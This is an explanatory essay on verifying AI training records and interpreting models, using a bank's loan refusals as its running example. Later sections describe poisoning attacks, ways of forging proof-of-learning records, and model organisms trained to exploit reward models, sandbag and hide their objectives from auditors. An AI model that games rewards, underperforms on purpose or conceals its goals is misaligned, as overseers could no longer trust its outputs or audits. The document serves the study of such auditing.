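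The bank could repeat its own fine-tuning several times with the district's old refusals and several times without them, then compare how often the resulting models approve similar applicants. To separate the effect of those files from the effect of having less data, it should also remove an equal number of random files in separate runs. This test needs no attribution scores. If removing the refusals raises approvals by more than different seeds and random removals can explain, the refusals contributed to the bias. If approvals don't change, the bank has ruled out only its own files as a cause, since the model could have learned to avoid the district before the bank received it.

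## Records and proofs of training: was the model trained on the data its maker names?

Attribution methods can only rank the examples they receive. If the bank leaves a folder of old refusals out of its records, the methods cannot score those refusals. An outsider therefore needs evidence that the list of training data is complete and that training on it produced this model. A developer's own account, such as the training-data summary that EU law requires, does not provide this evidence.

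Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that outsiders currently have no practical way to confirm that a leading language model's published weights came from its published data, even when the developer also releases the training code. With open-source software, anyone can rebuild a program from its code and compare the result bit by bit with the version they downloaded. The equivalent for a language model is retraining, which few can afford and which would almost certainly produce different weights anyway.

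### Why the same training gives different weights

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of threads, and their scheduling affects the order in which the partial sums are added. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so small differences grow. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), training on different types of GPU can give models with similar overall accuracy but very different predictions on individual inputs.

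Developers can force a fixed order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the slowdown at 1.6–8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight identical GPUs. Forcing a fixed order is much harder with one common way of splitting larger models across GPUs, where existing settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-billion-parameter model whose every training step gives identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The team released the data, the weights saved every 100 steps and a hash for each step (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes). Anyone can re-run a stretch of the training and compare hashes, but checking the whole record means repeating the whole run. The core matrix operations ran several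 times slower than usual, and the team trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model used.

### Recomputing part of the run

Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Proof-of-Learning*, tolerates small differences instead of eliminating them.

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data batches and settings used in between.
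2. A verifier picks some intervals, loads the weights from the start of each and repeats the updates.
3. The verifier accepts the record if the recomputed weights land close enough to the saved ones.

The verifier picks the intervals with the largest weight changes, on the theory that those are the hardest to fake. But a forger can pass the check without training the model, by producing a chain of saved weights in which every link is within the tolerance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that built such chains with less work than honest training requires. The verifier also has to see the weights, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicted commercial developers would resist.

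In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a test that needs less computation. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so its saved weights should carry traces of the declared data in the declared order. But those traces remain when a developer secretly adds extra data, which is what would worry the refused applicant.

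SciCheck tries to make forgery riskier by choosing what to recompute after the trainer can no longer change the record. The trainer first posts a blueprint that fixes the data, architecture and procedure. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes one hash covering all the weights saved during it. A random draw then selects ten stretches of 50 steps for the verifier to re-run. If a share s of the run is fake, the probability that k draws all miss it is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. For a run that is one-tenth fake, ten draws miss 35% of the time, and getting below 5% takes 29 draws. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, 31–47% of runs that were one-tenth fake passed, and no run that was half fake passed.

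SciCheck also compares the run's gradient statistics with those of a reference run performed by the verifier. This can expose someone who tampers with every step, but not a forger who copies genuine statistics. The reference run also makes verification take more compute than retraining the model. More seriously, a trainer who tampers with only one stretch of the run is caught 1.5–12% of the time. The protocol as described doesn't check that the stretches join up and end at the submitted model, so a trainer could record one run and submit the result of another. Comparing the hashes at each join would fix that, but Nguyen and colleagues have not implemented it.

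*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that recomputes some of the updates on the trainer's own machines during training. The program records fingerprints of each data batch and of the weights before and after each update, chains the records together so that nobody can alter one later, and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. To fingerprint the weights quickly, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much thinner matrix and hashes the product. Changing only a few weights would almost certainly change the product, so cheating requires altering many weights at once, which replay is more likely to expose. Outsiders can check the finished chain on one ordinary processor core and ask whether a particular document was in the training data.

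Liu and Sharma detected undeclared data almost every time once there was enough of it to poison a model. However, they spread that data evenly over the training run, which makes it easier to detect. If replay is the only defence and has a 1% chance of catching each bad update, the probability that k bad updates all escape is 0.99ᵏ, or about 8% for 250 updates and 90% for ten.

The bigger worry is that the party being checked controls the computer that runs the recording program. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or modify it. Cryptographers broke the original 2003 design for hiding keys in this way within about a year, so I would want people to try to break this one before relying on it.

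### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the weights or the data. The developer first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that bind it to a dataset and starting weights. It then translates each training update into equations in whole-number arithmetic and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them.

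Most of these equations are long sums, because each entry in a matrix product is a sum. In the sumcheck method, the verifier sends a random challenge in each round and the problem halves in size, so a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds. A false total has a negligible probability of passing. Checking the finished proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow.

*zkDL* (2023) cut this to under a second per update for a network with ten million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed. Each proof takes two to four minutes on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, a bank could prove a 1,000-step fine-tuning run in under three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for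 LLMs* (2025) describes a proof of this kind that fails if the developer swaps in an example from outside the declared data.

Pretraining is harder to prove. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, a fairly old image classifier. Their own system avoids this computation by proving instead how a committed model scores on text that an auditor chooses after the commitment. A bank could use it to prove a fairness figure while keeping its model's weights secret, but the proof doesn't show which data the model was trained on.

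Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that whole-number equations describe a rounded copy of the training rather than what the GPUs did. They propose checking the real GPU arithmetic at randomly chosen steps, and estimate an overhead of roughly 2–10% for the trainer. Their proposal is a blueprint with thirteen open problems, and they expect a working proof of concept to take about three years.

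### Trusting the chip instead of the developer

Some processors can run a program in an area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies. In attested training, the chip also signs hashes of the training data and the final weights, so a verifier can compare all three hashes with what the developer declared.

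In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the developer could tamper with, and training reads them in random order. The system therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order.

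This is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but the verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, and the security analysis excludes physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing. Newer hardware may remove some of the limits on size. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends to the links between GPUs, which are needed to train a large model.

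| Approach | What the verifier has to trust | Largest model tested | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | The library that fixes the arithmetic | 1 billion parameters | Core operations several times slower |
| SciCheck | That the trainer cannot predict the draws | 0.5 million | 1.5–2.3 retrainings, paid by the verifier |
| Training Witnesses | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
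| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning | Cryptographic assumptions | 13 billion, single steps | About 1,000 times the step |
| Attested hardware | The chip makers | Small models or fine-tuning, according to Zingg and colleagues | Under 11% for common operations in Chantasantitam and colleagues' system |

The overhead of proof-of-learning depends on how many checkpoints the developer stores and how many training intervals the verifier repeats. The method's original tests used image classifiers far smaller than today's language models.

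All these records start from an initial set of weights. If the bank downloaded a base model and fine-tuned it, even a flawless record of the fine-tuning doesn't verify the base model's training data. A hash also shows only that the loan files haven't changed, not that they were accurate.

### Checking someone else's attribution scores

Even with a sound record, an outsider has to trust the developer's attribution scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a protocol in which a prover computes the scores and a verifier with far less computing power checks them.

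Suppose a company pays its data suppliers in proportion to their scores. It could halve its bill by halving every score. A supplier might retrain some models on random subsets and measure how well the scores predict the results, but an average squared error of 0.22 is hard to interpret without knowing whether honestly computed scores would have given 0.022.

The verifier therefore checks that the submitted scores' error exceeds that of the best possible additive scores by no more than a tolerance ε. It can estimate the lowest achievable error without finding the scores that achieve it. Working alone, the verifier would need a number of retrainings proportional to 1/ε³. The protocol reduces this to 1/ε² by having the prover do part of the work and the verifier spot-check it, with one message in each direction. If both follow the protocol, the verifier gets nearly optimal scores with probability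 1 − δ. A dishonest prover, even with unlimited computing power, can get bad scores accepted with probability at most δ.

The number of retrainings doesn't grow with the dataset, but tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100. The verifier also needs the training set and enough hardware to train complete models, which might be realistic for the bank's fine-tuning but not for a leading model. The guarantee is relative to the best additive scores, which may predict poorly when examples interact.

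### Word-for-word matches

*OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a simpler approach to open models by finding long stretches of output that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the more distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them. An index of the corpus lets it search trillions of tokens in seconds.

A match shows that the text was in the corpus, which is useful for spotting copied passages or tracing a claim to a possible source. It doesn't show that the document caused the output, because the search doesn't use the model's weights and would return the same documents if a person had typed the text. If the refusal letter contains a stock sentence about debt, OLMoTrace might find it in a hundred letter templates, and the developer could remove any one of them without changing the letter or the decision. The search can also miss documents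 that influenced the output, because a model can learn from a document without repeating any of its wording.

### What the data taught

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that reading every training example may not reveal what a model will learn from them. They instructed a language model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that wasn't a plain number sequence, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, a model trained to behave badly passed on some of that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

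The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, and a calculation suggests why. If both start from the same weights and training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount u, then on any input the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Ju, where J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small step of training the student to imitate those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJu. The component of that step along u is proportional to uᵀJᵀJu = |Ju|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. This argument does not apply when the starting weights differ.

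Later work suggests that the transfer is fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it mostly to a small set of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have produced different outputs. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

Still, the result matters for models that count as fully open, because their developers often train them partly on text from other models. Zingg and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose post-training data for mathematics and coding consists largely of generated answers. A useful record would therefore have to name the model that generated each example and the base model from which that model was built.

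Deliberate poisoning poses a different problem because the harmful documents may be in the declared data but too few for anyone to notice. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred documents could plant a narrow behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. It is less clear whether this holds for much larger models or more complicated behaviours.

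Zingg and colleagues report that some detectors find poisoned models but often fail when the behaviour has no specific trigger. They suggest that developers publish a hash of their dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to select which documents the model trains on, and in what order. A malicious developer would probably have to add more poisoned documents to be sure that enough were selected, which would make them easier to find. But outsiders would still need proof that the developer trained on the selected sample.

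## Experiments that change a model's internals: is this the computation that decided?

A complete record of the bank's training data would not reveal what the model did with one application. If the applicant's district contributed to the refusal, some of the model's activations must carry information about the district, and changing them should change the decision. Anyone with the weights can test this, because they can record every activation, stop the computation partway, overwrite some of the activations and let the remaining layers run.

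### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To look for information about the district, the bank would run several thousand applications through the model, record the activations h at one layer and fit a formula w·h + b that is positive for applicants from the district and negative for everyone else. If the formula also works on new applications, that layer contains information about the district, and w is a concept direction for it.

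The probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. The postcode is on the form, so traces of it will pass through the layers even if no later step depends on them. A good score doesn't even show that the model learned anything about districts, because probes can also succeed on networks with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The equivalent control for a neural network is to repeat the whole analysis on copies with random weights, which cannot contain a learned mechanism. If k of B random copies score at least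 as well as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The same test on BERT, an older language model, used probes for whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. Random layers scramble the words without erasing them, so a probe can presumably still detect a word like "awful".

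In a third test, probes predicted a place's location from its name. A probe already reached an R² of about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect, using only the numbers that the model looks up for each word before any layer runs. Random layers reduced this to 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last few layers. So the model computes something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

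### Swapping one activation between two runs

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the decision. The example below uses invented numbers for the margin between "approve" and "deny", where a negative margin means "deny".

1. Clean run: run the model on the applicant's real form. The margin is −1.2.
2. Altered run: change only the postcode, to one in a richer district, and run the model again, saving every activation. The margin is +0.8.
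3. Swap: run the real form again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the altered run, then let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure: if the margin is now +0.3, the swap has closed 1.5 of the 2.0 points between the two runs, or 75%.

Repeating the last two steps for other layers and positions in the text maps where the postcode affects the decision. Repeating the process with the debt changed instead of the postcode would show where, if anywhere, the reason given in the refusal letter enters the computation.

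The swapped value comes from a real run, so its size is normal for the model, an advantage over the exaggerated doses in Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment on mortgage applications. But the model may never produce a mixture of activations from two runs on its own. Méloux and colleagues cite research showing that results depend on how the experimenter designs the swap, and that replacing only part of an activation can make the model use a path it normally doesn't.

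### From single swaps to a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components that supposedly carries out one identifiable computation. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour remains.

Kevin Wang and colleagues published one of the best-known circuits in 2022. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and measured the margin by which the model scored the right answer, "Mary", above "John". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a final group copies the remaining name into the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of the heads outside the circuit with its average,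 the model kept 87% of the margin.

That figure is an average over sentences built from a few templates. It doesn't mean that the circuit explains 87% of the model or would work on sentences with a different structure. Larger models may be harder to explain. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to explain how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performs one task. The work took months, and the components the researchers found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. It is also unclear where one circuit stops and another starts. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that this is the main problem and that researchers have treated it as a detail.

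### Units that a person can name

A list of attention heads doesn't show what information passes between them, and single neurons are often hard to interpret. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's researchers found most neurons in language models looked like "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". They attributed this to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

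Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts as arrows at 120° to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes for all three, so it is hard to interpret on its own. If only one concept is present, comparing both activations with each arrow identifies it. If the first two are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of those two concepts registers at only half strength. This packing therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

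A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the features packed together in a model's activations, x. It computes a list of features much longer than x, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of the activations, x̂ = Vf + c. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features, so only a few features are active for any given text. A person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

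Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. That is good evidence that the feature affects the output. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million are a small fraction of them.

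A sparse autoencoder's features don't capture anything in the reconstruction error x − x̂, so a list of harmless features doesn't show that the model is harmless. The feature labels can also be wrong. AI Frontiers reports that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including a test in which they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

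### Attribution graphs

Circuit tracing (Anthropic, 2025) identifies features and then works out how they interact. Researchers build a replacement model in which sparse features replace the neurons, and run it on a single prompt. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones. In the resulting attribution graph, the nodes are input words, features and possible outputs, and arrows show the contributions between them. Extra nodes represent whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce.

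Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the graph, "Dallas" activates a feature for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. The graph describes the stand-in model, so researchers have to confirm it by changing features in the original model. When Anthropic's team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

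Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An auditor who picks 20 refused applications might get a usable graph for about five. Those five could be unrepresentative, since simple computations are probably easier to trace.

### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations. One such tool, an activation oracle, takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them, such as "Does this applicant come from a poor district?" Its developers train it on activations for which they know the right answers, for instance because they chose the text that produced them.

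A natural-language autoencoder uses two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description should include what matters most in the activation. This training doesn't require examples of correct descriptions.

An oracle may answer with a plausible guess. If the activation reveals only that the text is a mortgage refusal, the oracle might answer that the applicant has too much debt, because that is a common reason for refusals. An autoencoder's rebuilding error provides some protection against this, but a description may still contain a false detail that does not increase that error. Its choice of words may also carry information that a human reader would miss. Even a true description, like a probe's result, may reflect information in the activation that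 no later layer uses. If a description mentions the district, the auditor still has to patch that activation and see whether the decision changes.

### When either of two inputs is enough

Suppose neuron A responds to postcodes in the poor district and neuron B responds to employers' addresses there. A later unit fires if either is on, and pushes the decision towards refusal. The refused applicant lives and works in the district, so both neurons are on.

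| Applicant | Intervention | A | B | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives and works in the district | None | On | On | Fires |
| Same | Switch off A | Off | On | Fires |
| Same | Switch off B | On | Off | Fires |
| Same | Switch off both | Off | Off | Silent |
| Lives and works elsewhere | None | Off | Off | Silent |
| Same | Switch on A | On | Off | Fires |
| Same | Switch on B | Off | On | Fires |

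An auditor who switches off one neuron at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. The standard circuit test has a related problem, because a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B each give the right result for both applicants. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

Méloux and colleagues work through an abstract version of this case and show that switching neurons on resolves it. If the circuit contained only B, turning on A would have no effect, but the unit fires. Turning on B rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons.

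Activation patching can therefore give different results depending on its direction. Copying A's value from the approved applicant's run into the refused applicant's run changes nothing, while copying it the other way makes the unit fire. If the unit needed both neurons, only the first patch would change its output. An auditor should patch in both directions, but even that can fail. If a unit fires when at least two of three neurons are on, it won't respond to switching one off when all are on, or one on when all are off. The auditor would have to patch pairs of neurons, and 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs.

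Real models contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copied the name "Mary", other heads did much of the copying instead. Researchers call this self-repair the hydra effect. Because of it, if removing a component has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the component played no part.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence could single it out from all the alternatives under consideration. Méloux and colleagues argue that the answers to the most common questions in interpretability are not identifiable. They cite exhaustive searches of toy networks, which found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when counting only circuits that were both accurate and minimal. The searches also found such circuits in random networks.

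A stricter test starts with a proposed algorithm, such as "find the district, then look up its refusal rate". Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network, swap that part's activations between runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This kind of intervention settled the case of the two neurons. But if the matching is flexible enough, a network can pass the test without implementing the algorithm. Related methods have even produced explanations for random networks.

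Random-network controls catch some of these errors, and several versions take little compute. A researcher can shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of the network or rotate the activations at one layer without retraining anything. These controls also matter for sparse autoencoders, since researchers have found seemingly interpretable features in untrained language models. The features may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. But these controls would not have helped with neurons A and B, because both circuits are real.

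Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report all the explanations that fit, along with their uncertainty, rather than pick one. Adding interventions can only shrink that set, as long as some explanation in it is exactly right. They concede that finding interventions that distinguish the candidates is an open problem for large networks.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both imply that the refused applicant's district counted against her, so an auditor could report that much without choosing between them. The choice would matter if the bank planned to fix the bias by deleting the postcode from its forms, because that would work if the circuit with only A is correct but not if the circuit with only B is.

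### Are single neurons readable after all?

If individual neurons had clear meanings, researchers could study the model itself rather than an approximation of it. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons can be this clear. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, including a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. He now believes that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and car fronts share. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the model's last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

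Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The gap is due partly to better tools and partly to how he defines a job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which Cammarata treats as one job with offshoots. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one counts, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

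Cammarata's colleagues then tested whether descriptions of neurons predict which text activates them. Successful prediction is better evidence than a label that looks right. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Given an AI-written description of a neuron, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easier than telling it from a passage about Utah.

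In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of this account. It examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both a Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. It added the name "John" both times, which is what the two cases have in common. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

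They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Clear labels therefore don't solve the backup problem. Neurons A and B would both have clear labels, but removing only one of them would still change nothing.

To estimate how many neurons a person would have to read, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. As models grew, the share of neurons they needed for each token fell, but the number rose. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. It rose much less in some other families, such as Granite, where the increase was 1.4-fold. inneratom-ai also calculated that the Qwen model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%,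 if the count includes an always-on sub-network that Goodfire had left untouched.

Nobody could check an explanation with 286,000 parts, however clear each part was, but explaining a narrow behaviour may take far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also found small groups of neurons for the step from a city to its state, and changing these altered the model's answer. The bank's question about one district is closer to these narrow cases than to explaining everything the model does, but a mortgage decision is probably more complicated than verb agreement.

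Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, but little in neurons. If that is right, a probe or patch applied to the residual stream can still mix concepts. The experiments also used open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably does.

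Other researchers disagree about how much has changed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reported Nanda's objection that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. The later experiments address Potts's complaint better than Nanda's.

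### The dispute over verifying safety from the inside

Amodei's April 2025 case for interpretability is largely about deception. If a model has learned to deceive people, its answers are poor evidence of what it will do. He compares questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. A safe model and a dangerous one could also give identical answers to every test question. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that is highly likely to find problems such as lying, power-seeking and weaknesses in safeguards. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

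Nanda once accepted this reasoning but now rejects it. He agrees that a deceptive model could pass tests of its outputs, but thinks people have held those tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. The tools for reading internals also make errors, such as the part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Most claims about a model's internals have no ground truth to check against, so researchers cannot measure how often they are wrong. If they find no deceptive mechanism, they may have missed one. Nanda doubts that interpretability can provide very high confidence, such as 99.9%, that a catastrophe will be prevented.

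He still wants to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, which makes sense if its mistakes differ from those of other tests. Suppose a test of outputs and a test of internals each miss 10% of dangerous models. Only 1% of dangerous models pass both tests if the misses are independent, but 10% do if both tests miss the same models.

Researchers can partly answer the complaint about ground truth by planting behaviours in models and checking whether their tools find them. The point about absence is harder to answer. Someone who understood 99.9% of a model could, in principle, run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden there. Nanda replies that the part they thought they understood might still hide something, for instance in the exact values of its activations. Nobody is near 99.9%, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current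 understanding of leading models at less than 0.01%.

A more modest proposal is to measure whether deception is common or rare in a model, and whether it is increasing from one version to the next, without trying to find every instance. That would be much easier and might work for a general tendency to deceive, but not for a model that behaves well until it sees one secret phrase.

Examining a model's internals can also disprove a claim that something is absent from the model, though it can't prove such a claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped show how. A low score on a test of that knowledge would have been misleading for these models.

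AI Frontiers raises a more basic objection, that neural networks may not contain mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The commentary also lists methods that looked promising and then disappointed, such as maps of important pixels that barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers.

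The argument about size is convincing against a complete explanation of a model, but most claims that need checking are narrower. For example, checking whether a postcode affected a loan decision doesn't require compressing terabytes into a paragraph. The comparison with weather is also imperfect, because researchers can rerun a neural network exactly and change any number in it, while meteorologists can't do either with the atmosphere. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* disputes that interpretability has a poor track record, citing interpretable circuits and meaningful structure that researchers have found in activations, although Goodfire's business depends on that view.

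The AI Frontiers article, whose author has helped develop representation engineering, recommends it as an alternative to tracing circuits. The method strengthens or weakens patterns across many neurons, such as a concept direction for honesty, to change the model's behaviour. The same controls still apply. If the bank removed a "district" direction from its model and approvals in the district rose, it would also need to try removing random directions of the same size, and check that approvals elsewhere hadn't risen just as much.

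## Tests on models with planted behaviours: do the tools find what is known to be there?

Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary model has learned, so researchers test their tools on models they have trained to have a known behaviour. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour examines the model with a tool, and the researchers check whether the investigator identifies it. They repeat the test with a different tool, or with none, to see how much the tool contributed.

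Samuel Marks and colleagues used this design in 2025 for an "auditing game" with human teams. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, and trained it not to disclose this. Three of the four teams identified the hidden objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, describe a game with less encouraging results from the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained models to sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose, and another team tried ten detection methods, none of which reliably identified the sandbagging models.

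Games like these need skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer. Later tests therefore use language models as investigators.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to compare tools on a large scale. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

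The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained each model not to disclose its behaviour, making one version with a weaker method and one with a stronger method, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The document-trained models disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this last step and on about 2% after training with the stronger method.

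The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an additional tool. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internals. The agent ended each audit with up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each target model 16 times in each configuration.

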